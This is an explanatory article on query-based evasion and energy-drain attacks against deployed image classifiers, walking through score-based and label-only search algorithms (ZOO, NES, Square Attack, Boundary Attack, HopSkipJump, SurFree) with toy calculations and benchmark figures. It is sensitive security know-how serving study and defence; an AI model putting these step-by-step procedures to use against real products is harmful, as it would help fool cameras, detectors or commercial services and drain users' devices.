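# Query-based evasion attacks on deployed machine learning models, and what they cost battery-powered devices

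## What can an attacker do to a model they can only send inputs to?

In a query-based evasion attack, an attacker tries to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer by sending it inputs and using each output to adjust the next input. The attacker does not need to influence how the model is built or see its internals. Someone with the same access may instead try to make the machine running the model use as much time or energy as possible, regardless of the answer. Both attacks matter for battery-powered phones, cameras, drones and sensors that run models, because processing any input uses some of the battery's charge.

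### How a classifier reaches an answer

A doorbell camera can use a machine learning model to alert its owner when a person comes to the door. In the training stage, the camera's maker collects many images, has people label each one "person" or "no person", and runs an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers, often millions of them) until the model's answers match the labels as closely as possible. In the deployment stage, the maker installs the finished model in the camera, where it classifies new, unlabelled images. An attacker who can reach the training stage can tamper with the data or the parameters, which researchers call poisoning, whereas evasion happens entirely after deployment.

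The doorbell model is a classifier, which sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers first compute a confidence score for each class, say 0.93 for "person" and 0.07 for "no person", and then choose a label by taking the highest score or comparing one score with a threshold. A query is one input together with the answer the sender observes. An attacker can learn more from a query if the answer includes the scores, because a small change to the image usually changes the scores slightly but often leaves the label the same. The inputs at which the label changes make up the decision boundary.

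Suppose, for example, that an image had only two pixels, with brightness *a* and *b* between 0 and 255, and that the model computed *g* = 2*a* + *b* − 300 and returned "person" whenever *g* was zero or more. The decision boundary is the line 2*a* + *b* = 300. The image (100, 150) has *g* = 50, so its label is "person". *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes real two-class classifiers in the same form, as a continuous function whose sign determines the label. In a neural network the function is much more complicated, and the boundary is a surface in a space with as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. The attacker still tries to cross the boundary with only a small change to the image.

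### Evasion and the perturbation limit

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained, deployed model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. These definitions are of little use without a limit on the change, because an attacker could replace a picture of a burglar with one of an empty porch, and "no person" would then be the correct answer. Researchers therefore set a perturbation limit, which is the largest change to the original input that still counts as a success, measured by a stated distance.

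Research on images mostly uses two distances, L2 and L-infinity. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each number. If the attacker moves (100, 150) to (97, 146), the changes are 3 and 4, and the L2 distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. The L-infinity distance is the largest single change, which here is 4.

The choice between the two limits can decide whether an attack succeeds. In the toy model, an L-infinity limit of 20 lets the attacker darken both pixels by 20, giving (80, 130) and *g* = −10, so the label is no longer "person". Under an L2 limit of 20, the attacker can lower *g* by at most 20 × √5, or about 44.7, which leaves *g* at roughly 5 and the label unchanged.

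The two measures differ much more on real images. Changing each of 150,000 pixel values by a single step gives an L-infinity distance of 1 and an L2 distance of about 387, whereas turning one value from white to black gives 255 on both. An L2 figure therefore means little without the size of the image. Biggio and Roli (2017) give this warning in *Wild Patterns* about their own experiment on the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 kinds of object. They altered a picture of a laundry detergent so that the system took it for a cup, and the traces of tampering became barely visible only above an L2 distance of 150 to 200. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit on distance, so a claim that a model "resists evasion" applies only to a particular limit.

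Outside images, the limit on changes takes other forms. A spammer can change only so many words before the message stops working as an advertisement, and someone modifying a malicious PDF can add content to the file but cannot safely remove any. An attacker who wants a reliable result will make the largest change the limit allows, since an input that only just crosses the decision boundary is easy to stop by shifting the threshold slightly. For this reason, Biggio and Roli think it a misconception that adversarial changes should be as small as possible.

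### One capability, two aims

Most of this vocabulary now follows a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks on predictive models by what the attacker wants to break. An integrity violation makes the model misperform by producing the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model.

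They then list six capabilities an attacker might have. Five are control over the training data, the labels on those data, the model's parameters, the source code, and the inputs at test time. The other is query access, the ability to submit inputs and receive labels or confidence scores. It is the most modest of the six, since ordinary customers have it too.

An attacker with only query access can still pursue all three goals. They can carry out black-box evasion, which is an integrity violation, and energy-latency attacks, which use inputs to increase the energy or time a model uses and which Vassilev and colleagues class as availability breakdowns. They can also copy the model or extract private data. The energy-latency entry is fairly new. In Biggio and Roli's equivalent table from 2017, the cell for availability attacks through test inputs is blank. This is partly because the definitions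 differ. Biggio and Roli meant wrong answers so numerous that the system becomes useless, while NIST's definition also covers a right answer that arrives too late.

Comparing the two aims requires units of energy and power. The joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 2 watts for half a second uses 1 joule. Battery makers usually work in watt-hours. One watt-hour is the energy used by drawing one watt for an hour, or 3,600 joules.

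Suppose, for illustration, that the doorbell camera has a 10 watt-hour battery and uses 1 joule per query, including waking up, sensing, computing and transmitting. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box evasion methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A search of 800 queries would use 800 joules, a little over 2% of the battery. This drain is a side effect that doesn't help the attacker, and it happens even if the search fails.

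For an energy-latency attacker, using up those 800 joules is the goal, and 2% is a poor result. This attacker wants to send more queries, or queries that each use more energy, and may build sponge examples, which are inputs designed to use as much energy or time as possible. The attack can succeed even if the model labels every input correctly. An evasion attacker wants a wrong answer in as few queries as possible. The low query counts that evasion papers report as an achievement therefore make those methods bad at draining a battery. Evidence that an attack is good at evasion should not count as evidence that it is good at draining batteries, or vice versa.

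### What the attacker knows

Query access is a capability, separate from how much the attacker knows, which is usually classed as white-box, grey-box or black-box.

With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. A gradient lists how strongly the output responds to each input number. In the toy model it is (2, 1), so darkening the first pixel changes the output twice as much as darkening the second. Few real attackers have this much access, but Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study the case to test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

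With black-box access, the attacker can send queries but cannot see the parameters or the training data, and has to work out from the model's answers which way to change an input. Grey-box access falls between black-box and white-box access. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may be able to collect data much like the training data. Such an attacker can train a surrogate, a stand-in model under their own control, and Biggio and colleagues suggest labelling its training data by querying the target.

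The term "black-box" somewhat overstates how little the attacker knows. As Biggio and Roli point out, the attacker always knows what the system is for, and usually what kind of input it looks at. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels. Someone attacking a malware detector first has to find out whether it watches programs run, because if it does, inserting code that never executes won't change its output.

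### How the field got here

Research on these attacks began with spam filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer knows everything about the filter and changes a message with the least effort needed to get it through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this assumption of full knowledge unrealistic. Their spammer instead sends messages to a test account behind the filter and sees which ones are blocked. They trained two linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature of a message, on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and simulated the spammer's search against each. The median search took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on the list of words available to the spammer. These medians exclude the runs (about 16% for one filter and 28% for the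 other) in which the spammer never found a single feature that changed the filter's decision.

Query-only attacks are older than the gradient attacks that made the subject famous. The gradient attacks came in 2013, when Biggio and colleagues and, independently, a group led by Christian Szegedy used gradients to craft adversarial examples. Szegedy's group attacked deep image networks with changes almost invisible to the eye. Before 2013, some researchers had hoped that nonlinear models would be hard to evade. Biggio and Roli recall a PDF malware detector whose designers got only 0.025% of malicious files past it with the most aggressive attack they could think of. The same designers later used the gradient method to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

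Researchers later returned to query attacks, this time against deep networks, and the number of queries fell to the hundreds that NIST now cites. The tasks differ, so the drop from Lowd and Meek's figures doesn't reliably measure progress. Their spammer could only add or remove whole words and tried to change as few as possible, whereas an attacker working on images can change continuous values by tiny amounts.

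### Where the queries arrive

*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attack techniques from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, lists mobile devices and edge devices, such as sensor platforms, among the possible targets. An edge device runs the model itself, near where the data are produced. The catalogue has separate entries for three ways of reaching a model, which differ in who supplies the energy and in how much of the model's output the attacker sees.

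One way to send inputs is through an online interface, usually a paid one. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* stresses that this access is legitimate: the attacker is a customer sending requests in the normal way. The answers come back cleanly, often with scores, and the owner's servers use the energy needed to produce them. Attackers do probe online services at scale. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. These attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people, not a gradual search along a decision boundary. Vassilev and colleagues also describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, where researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and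 blurring, with no sign of optimisation.

An attacker can also query a model inside a device they own. MITRE's *AI-Enabled Product or Service* notes that a product can give indirect access to the model inside it and may reveal details in logs or metadata. Someone who buys a doorbell camera can query it repeatedly without paying for each query and, if the camera works offline, without being monitored. Microsoft's Azure Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them, tried something similar in 2020. According to PromptRiskDB's *Threat intelligence atlas*, it planned to use an automated system to keep altering an image until a new Microsoft product for running AI at the edge misclassified it. Such a search drains the attacker's own battery, so it is pointless as an energy attack, but it can be very useful preparation for attacking other units of the same product, which probably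 run the same model.

The remaining case is an attacker who can reach the model only through the sensor of someone else's device. MITRE's *Physical Environment Access* covers attackers who influence a model by changing what its sensors collect. Vassilev and colleagues describe two examples: printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition, and stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. The attacker cannot set pixel values directly, and distance, angle and lighting distort whatever they put in front of the lens. They often see no score, and sometimes not even a label, only a light coming on or a door staying shut. This severely hampers evasion, and an attacker would do better to search for an adversarial example on their own unit and bring the finished one to the victim's device. An attacker who wants to drain the battery loses much less, because the victim's camera uses energy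 on every image it processes, whether or not the attacker learns the result.

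## How does the search work when the model returns confidence scores?

Someone who has only bought the doorbell camera can't compute its model's gradient, but they can estimate it if the camera returns a confidence score with each label. They alter the input slightly, send it, and measure how much the score changes. Researchers call this kind of search a score-based attack.

### Six queries against a toy model

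Suppose a model takes two numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns a score for "person" equal to sigmoid(2*a* − *b*). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), squeezes any number *z* into the range from 0 to 1. The label is "person" when the score is at least 0.5. An attacker who doesn't know the formula starts at (1, 0.5) and sends these queries:

| Query | Input (*a*, *b*) | Score for "person" |
|---|---|---|
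| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.818 |
| 2 | (1.1, 0.5) | 0.846 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.786 |
| 4 | (1, 0.6) | 0.802 |
| 5 | (1, 0.4) | 0.832 |
| 6 | (0.4, 1.1) | 0.426 |

Queries 2 and 3 are 0.2 apart in *a* and about 0.06 apart in score, so the slope for *a* is about 0.30. Queries 4 and 5 give a slope of about −0.15 for *b*. The score rises with *a* and falls with *b*, so the attacker lowers *a* and raises *b*, each by 0.6, and the label flips on the sixth query.

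The attacker used only the signs of the slopes. That is enough here under an L-infinity limit, because each number can change by the full limit regardless of the others, and any limit above 0.5 would allow a successful attack. Under an L2 limit, the sizes of the slopes matter too. The shortest route to the decision boundary moves *a* twice as far as *b*, to (0.4, 0.8), an L2 distance of 0.67. Moving both by 0.6 is an L2 distance of 0.85.

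The same measurement works for any input *x* and any score *f*:

slope for number *i* ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ)] / 2*h*

Here *h* is the size of the probe (0.1 in the toy example), and *e*ᵢ means that only the *i*-th number changes. This formula is called the symmetric finite difference. Its error shrinks with the square of *h*, so halving *h* cuts the error to about a quarter.

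Estimating the gradient takes two queries per input dimension. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 dimensions, so one full estimate takes 301,056 queries. An attack may need hundreds of estimates, one for each step.

### Which number to push down

A classifier with a thousand classes may return a thousand scores, which the attacker has to combine into one number. The usual choice is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. An untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do, succeeds once the margin falls below zero. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and instead reduces the gap between the highest score among the other classes and the target's score. Targeted attacks are harder, so a query count means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack it describes.

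*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes score-based attacks as a single loop. The attacker generates a candidate within the perturbation limit, queries the model, and keeps the candidate if the margin has fallen. The loop ends when the margin drops below zero or the query budget runs out. Methods differ mainly in how they generate the next candidate, and generating it may itself take many queries. They all rely on accurate scores, which is why some defences alter the scores.

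### Probing a few numbers at a time

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable on large images by estimating only part of the gradient at a time. It picks 128 pixel values at random, estimates a slope for each, changes those 128, then picks another batch.

They also reduced the number of values to search by using a coarser pattern of changes. Their target was Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset and takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 numbers. They searched for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and enlarged it to cover the image. For difficult images, they later switched to finer patterns and probed most often in the regions that had already changed most, usually near the main object.

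The search uses the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all of its confidence, and small changes to the input then barely affect the score. In the toy model at (5, 0.5), the score is 0.99993, and moving *a* by 0.1 changes it by less than 0.00002. The logarithm of the "person" score minus the logarithm of the "no person" score is 2*a* − *b*, so the same move changes that difference by 0.2.

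In the hardest case Chen and colleagues report, they tried to make the network classify an image of a bagel as a "grand piano". The network initially gave "bagel" 97.0% confidence and "grand piano" 0.0006%. The search first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, counting two for each slope. Without the switch from coarse to finer patterns, it still had not succeeded after 20,000 rounds.

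### Probing in random directions

An attacker can also change every number at once, in a random direction, and measure the slope along that direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) did this in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* using natural evolution strategies (NES), an existing method for optimising a function without computing its gradient.

The toy model shows why it works. An attacker at (1, 0.5) can probe in the direction (1, 1) by querying (1.1, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.4). The scores are 0.832 and 0.802, so the slope along that direction is 0.15. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives (0.15, 0.15), which has the wrong sign for *b*. Probing in the direction (1, −1) gives a slope of 0.45 and a result of (0.45, −0.45). The average of the two results is (0.30, −0.15), the same as the gradient from finite differences. The result from a single direction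 can be misleading, but averaging over many directions tends to cancel the errors.

Ilyas and colleagues write the estimate as follows:

gradient ≈ (1/σ*n*) × the sum over *i* of *f*(*x* + σδᵢ)·δᵢ

Each δᵢ is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, one for each dimension of the input. The constant σ sets the size of the probes, and *n* is the number of queries. The probes come in opposite pairs, δ and −δ, as in the toy example. After each estimate, the attacker moves each number in the input by a small fixed step according to the sign of its estimated slope, then trims any change that exceeds the perturbation limit.

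The search takes fewer queries because *n* no longer has to match the number of dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues set *n* to 50, which means 50 queries per step by their formula but 100 by their pseudocode, which counts pairs. At 50 queries, the 25 pairs give only a very rough estimate of the gradient for an image with 268,203 numbers, but each step needs to help only on average. Their median attack took 11,550 queries, which is 231 steps at 50 queries each.

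### Searching without slopes

*Square Attack*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), drops the gradient altogether and uses random search. Every query tests a complete candidate, and the attacker spends none on measuring slopes. Under an L-infinity limit, the search runs like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by the full limit, at random.
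2. Choose a square at a random position and reset the change inside it, again picking the full limit up or down for each colour.
3. Query the model with the new image.
4. Keep the new square if the margin has fallen, and otherwise go back to the previous image.
5. Stop if the label is wrong, and otherwise return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

In a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels near the cap of 10,000 queries. The search changes nearly every number in each candidate by the full amount allowed, because successful L-infinity attacks usually do so anyway. In the toy model with a limit of 0.6, only four candidates change both numbers by the full amount, and one of them, (0.4, 1.1), flips the label.

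The shape of the changes strongly affects how many queries the attack needs. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time, slide small square filters across the image, and a square patch completely covers more filter positions than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed scattered pixels, with independent signs, the average number of queries on one network rose from 73 to 401.

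Random search can also work when gradients are misleading. Some defences make a network's gradients unhelpful for finding adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist close to the original input. On one such network, which classifies handwritten digits, a white-box gradient attack with 100 restarts left 36.0% of the answers correct at an L2 limit of 2.5, while a single run of Square Attack left 2.4% correct. A model that withstands a white-box gradient attack may therefore still be vulnerable to an attacker who sees only its scores.

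### How far the query counts fell

The figures below are historical, and all come from ImageNet images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 allows each value to change by up to about 13 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Source and year | Network | Wrong label sought | Limit | Success rate | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | Inception-v3 | any | none set (average L2 change 1.2) | 88.9% | up to 384,000 |
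| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Inception-v3 | chosen at random | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.2% | median 11,550 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | Inception-v3 | any | L-infinity 0.05 | 99.7% | median 24, average 197 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | any | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | median 11, average 73 |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | VGG-16 | any | L-infinity 0.05 | 100% | median 1, average 31 |

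The drop from 11,550 to 24 queries on Inception-v3 overstates the progress, since Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks and Andriushchenko and colleagues report untargeted ones. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that their method needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation, but they did not compare it directly with *ZOO* because the two methods measure distance differently. The query count also depends on the distance limit. Under an L2 limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception-v3 and failed on 7.1% of images.

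The median of 1 on VGG-16 means that the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the successful attacks. At the 1 joule per query assumed earlier for the doorbell camera, the Square Attack averages in the table equal 31 to 197 joules, at most 0.6% of its battery. The 384,000 queries allowed in 2017 would use more than ten full charges.

Papers on these attacks usually average query counts over successful attacks only, which makes a method look more efficient if it fails on difficult images. On Inception-v3 under the L2 limit, SimBA averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images on which all three attacks they compared had succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

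### Comparisons under the same conditions

In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) rebuilt 29 query-based attacks in one codebase and ran them on the same images and networks. Among score-based methods, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, was the best of those that estimate gradients from queries alone. MCG and PRGF did better still by combining queries with a surrogate model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six attacks from the benchmark's code for comparison.

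Zheng and colleagues also looked at why some attacks take many more queries than others. The ranking of methods barely changed when they drew new sets of 1,000 images, but the number of queries varied greatly between images. The images that resisted every method or took a very large number of queries lay far from the decision boundary, so the attacker had to change them more. ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer networks, also took more queries for each success than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues link this to smoother decision boundaries, which leave fewer nearby regions where the label is wrong. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because their evidence is a set of plotted slices through the boundaries.

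Work from 2026 supports the finding that newer networks are harder to attack. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* reports that Square Attack still needs fewer queries on average than the paper's own method, but that the new method needs significantly fewer on the 5% of images that are hardest for both. Square Attack's opening stripes also work poorly on transformers, which compare distant parts of an image directly and came into use for image classification after Square Attack was published. An attacker who relies on the well-known averages of 31 to 197 queries could therefore badly underestimate how many a current model requires.

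In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) allowed each attack only 100 queries per image. MCG fooled ResNet-50 on 82.6% of images, using an average of about 4 queries when it succeeded, but fooled Swin, a transformer, on only 23.8%. AdvFlow, which applies NES to a pre-trained image generator, fooled ResNet-50 on 18.6% of images and Swin on 4.1%. Song and colleagues report higher success rates for their own method on all eight networks they tested. Their method uses an image editor to change the background, the weather or an object's colour, with no numerical limit on the change, so its results don't show how well a network resists small perturbations.

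Other recent claims conflict. *BlackboxBench* ranks MCG first for both targeted and untargeted attacks. In the tests in *Latent Danger Zone* (2025), MCG's success rate stays below 13% in targeted attacks on convolutional networks, while the paper's own method reaches 93.7% on one of them with an average of 2.12 queries. That query count excludes the work of training the method's image generator in advance, and the researchers who proposed the method made the comparison themselves. *STROKE* (2026), which confines the changes to patches covering about 1% or 2% of the image, reports high success within a few thousand queries. It discloses that some of its baseline figures come from earlier papers rather than fully matched reruns.

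### What makes real cases harder

The toy attacker got a precise score after every query and could change either number by any amount. Real services often don't return such precise scores, and real inputs often can't be changed so freely.

Rounding can hide the slopes. If the toy model rounded its scores to one decimal place, all four probes would return 0.8 and both slopes would appear to be zero. The attacker could use larger probes instead. At plus and minus 0.5, the rounded scores are 0.9 and 0.6 for *a*, and 0.7 and 0.9 for *b*, so both slopes have the right sign. Larger probes are less reliable on a real network, though, because the score may rise and fall several times between the two points.

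The input may be rounded as well. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest change it can record is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues used probes of 0.0001, about a fortieth of that, which are too small for such a file to store. Both kinds of rounding should affect Square Attack less, because it changes values by 0.05 and needs to know only whether the margin fell. However, none of these papers tests rounded scores directly.

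Some services return scores for only a few top classes. In a targeted attack, the target class is then usually missing from the list, so the attacker has no score to raise. Ilyas and colleagues instead started from a picture of the target class and gradually blended in the original image while keeping that class on the list. When the model returned only its top label and that label's score, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of images, but the median number of queries rose from 11,550 to 49,624. In 2018 they used the approach on Google's Cloud Vision service, whose scores did not add up to one, and got it to label a picture of skiers "dog". For this attack they had to double the perturbation limit to 0.1.

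Programs are even harder to alter gradually, because an attacker can't add 1% of an instruction the way they can brighten a pixel by 1%, and a random edit may stop the program from running. A gradient may also point to a combination of features that no working file could have. The attacker therefore has to check both each candidate's score and whether it still works. Ilyas and colleagues describe how Xu and colleagues did this in 2016 for malware hidden in PDF files, using a genetic algorithm. The algorithm made many altered copies, kept the most promising and altered those again, until it found a file that the detector classed as harmless and that still did its damage.

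If a service returns labels without confidence scores, the attacker needs a different kind of search. According to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), powerful attacks that use scores need only dozens of queries, while attacks that use only labels need thousands.

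## How does the search work when the model returns only a label?

If the doorbell camera reports "person" or "no person" without a confidence score, the attacker can no longer measure slopes. In the toy model, all four probes around (1, 0.5) return "person", so the attacker can't tell from them which way to move. Hiding the scores slows the search but doesn't stop it, because the label still changes at the decision boundary. Close to the boundary, the attacker can use the label to tell which side a small change has landed on. Researchers call a search that uses only labels a decision-based or hard-label attack.

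A score-based search usually starts at the original input and changes it until the label is wrong. In most decision-based attacks, the attacker instead starts with an input that already has the wrong label, however little it resembles the original, and moves it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) traces the main ideas behind this search to research on digital watermarks that began in 1997. A watermark detector reports only whether an image contains a hidden mark, so someone trying to remove the mark without visibly damaging the image faced the same problem as an attacker who sees only a model's label.

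### Finding the boundary by bisection

The toy model returns "person" when 2*a* − *b* is zero or more. The attacker starts at (1, 0.5), which is a "person", and finds that (0, 0.5) is not. The boundary must cross the line between these two points. Bisection locates the crossing by testing the midpoint and keeping the half whose two ends have different labels:

1. (0.5, 0.5) returns "person", so the label changes between *a* = 0 and *a* = 0.5.
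2. (0.25, 0.5) returns "person", so it changes between 0 and 0.25.
3. (0.125, 0.5) returns "no person", so it changes between 0.125 and 0.25.

Ten queries narrow the crossing to 1/1,024 of the starting segment. The crossing is at (0.25, 0.5), 0.75 from the original input, and the attacker keeps the end with the wrong label, at about (0.249, 0.5). The second query landed exactly on the boundary, but the attacker couldn't know that from the label.

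On a real network, the line may cross the boundary several times. Bisection still finds a crossing, though perhaps not the one closest to the original. Even in the toy model, the attacker can do better than (0.25, 0.5), because the nearest boundary point is (0.4, 0.8), at a distance of 0.671. Decision-based attacks differ mainly in how they get from the first boundary point to a closer one.

### The Boundary Attack

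Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced a random walk that needs nothing but labels. Their Boundary Attack works like this:

1. Start from an image of random pixel values that has the wrong label. In a targeted attack, start from a picture of the target class.
2. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
3. If the label is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
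4. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. If either step brings back the original label, return to the previous image and try another random step.

In the toy model, the attacker steps sideways from (0.25, 0.5) to (0.26, 0.62), where the distance to the original is still 0.75 and the label is still "no person". The attacker then moves 5% of the way towards the original, to (0.297, 0.614), which cuts the distance to 0.712 without changing the label. If the attacker had instead stepped sideways to (0.26, 0.38), the model would have returned "person" and the attacker would have discarded the step.

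The attack adjusts its step sizes as it goes. If the boundary is roughly flat nearby, about half of the sideways steps should keep the wrong label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the boundary's curvature, so the attack shortens them. The steps towards the original also shrink as the image approaches it, and the search ends when they are close to zero.

Brendel and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet and two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On ResNet-50, its median squared change was less than half that of the Carlini-Wagner attack and about a third larger than that of DeepFool, both white-box methods. An attacker without scores or gradients could therefore find a perturbation about as small as these methods do, but only after about 1.2 million queries per image, compared with about 7 runs of the model and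 37 gradient computations for DeepFool.

A convincing image took far fewer queries. In one targeted example, the altered picture looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a dalmatian.

The Boundary Attack also succeeded on two networks whose scores were nearly useless to an attacker. They had been trained with defensive distillation, which pushes a network's scores towards 0 and 1 and makes its gradients vanish. A simple gradient attack failed on both. Distillation raised the median squared change the Boundary Attack needed by about a sixth on MNIST and slightly more than doubled it on CIFAR-10. Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial image recognition models without giving it their scores. The attack found adversarial examples for both, though most needed much larger changes than on the ImageNet networks.

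### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that brings back the original label, even though that answer also says something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate a gradient. Each round of their attack has three stages:

1. Bisect between the current wrong-label image and the original to get close to the boundary.
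2. Make many small random changes at that point and estimate the gradient from the labels.
3. Step in the estimated direction, into the wrong-label region, and bisect again.

The estimate in the second stage is:

gradient direction ≈ (1/*B*) × the sum over *b* of φ(*x* + δ*u*_b)·*u*_b

Here *x* is the boundary point, each *u*_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is the size of the probe and *B* is the number of directions. The value of φ is +1 if the model returns a wrong label and −1 if it returns the original label. The formula closely resembles the NES estimate for score-based attacks, with ±1 in place of the score. It works only near the boundary, because elsewhere φ is the same for every direction and the random directions roughly cancel out.

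At (0.249, 0.5) in the toy model, four probes of size 0.1 give:

| Direction *u* | Input | Label | φ·*u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.349, 0.5) | person | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0.249, 0.6) | no person | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.309, 0.58) | person | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.329, 0.44) | person | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The average is (−0.6, 0.2), so the attacker should lower *a* and raise *b*. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is (−2, 1), so the estimate is about 8 degrees off.

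In the first round, HopSkipJump takes a step equal in length to the current distance from the original. The step ends at about (−0.46, 0.74), which the model still labels "no person". Bisecting back towards (1, 0.5) gives the boundary point (0.306, 0.613) and reduces the distance from 0.75 to 0.703. Each further round turns the line from the original to the boundary point a little more towards the estimated gradient. With accurate estimates, the search settles at (0.4, 0.8), where that line meets the boundary at a right angle. An attacker who reused the same four directions in every round would end up at a distance of 0.678 instead of 0.671, so the attack draws new ones each time.

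Bisection leaves the image slightly on the wrong-label side, so φ is +1 more often than −1. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright correct the formula for this by subtracting the average φ from each φ, which makes the estimate less noisy.

On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 1,000 queries covers only about five rounds of HopSkipJump. The first round needs at least 127 queries: 100 for random directions, 26 for bisection at the precision that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright set, and one to check the step. The number of random directions then increases with the square root of the round number.

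### What Sign-OPT and SurFree save

OPT, an earlier attack, looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest. It measures the distance in each direction by bisection, which takes tens of queries. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) replaces most of these bisections with a single query each, because the attacker only needs to know whether a new direction is better than the current one.

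In the toy model, the boundary is 0.75 away when the attacker lowers *a* alone. Moving the same distance in the direction (−3, 1) leads to (0.29, 0.74), which the model labels "no person", so the boundary must be closer in that direction. Sign-OPT makes 200 such tests for each gradient estimate and combines the directions with weights of plus or minus one, much as HopSkipJump does.

On ResNet-50, with an L2 limit of 3 and 160,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 90% of images, compared with 34% for OPT and about 42% for the Boundary Attack. Cheng and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump needed similar numbers of queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

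Maho and colleagues noticed that in HopSkipJump and similar attacks, the distance to the original stays the same for long stretches while the attacker uses queries to estimate the next gradient. Their attack, SurFree, estimates no gradients. It picks one random direction at right angles to the line between the original and the boundary point, then tests a few points on an arc that curves from the boundary point towards the original.

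From (0.25, 0.5) in the toy model, SurFree first tries angles of 30 degrees on either side of the line, and the model returns "person" for both points. At 20 degrees, it returns "no person" for the point (0.34, 0.74). Bisecting between 20 and 30 degrees leads to (0.4, 0.8), the nearest boundary point, after at most 13 queries. The toy model is unusually easy because it has a straight boundary and only one direction to try. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,527 such directions, and each round explores one of them.

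Maho and colleagues also restricted the random directions to mostly smooth patterns within small blocks of pixels, which lowered SurFree's average distance after 1,000 queries from 17.20 to 10.22. HopSkipJump searched individual pixels in their comparison, so some of SurFree's advantage over it probably comes from the choice of patterns. At 10,000 queries, estimating gradients worked better. QEBA, which does so within smooth patterns, reached an average distance of 2.09, compared with 2.72 for SurFree.

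### Why a query count needs a perturbation limit

The toy attacker has an adversarial example at a distance of 1 after one query. The distance falls to 0.75 after 11 queries and to 0.703 after 26, when the first full round of HopSkipJump ends. More queries bring it closer to 0.671 but never below. The model mislabels the example throughout, so the attack succeeds once the distance is within the perturbation limit. This takes one query with a limit of 1 and 26 queries with a limit of 0.72, and it is impossible with a limit of 0.6.

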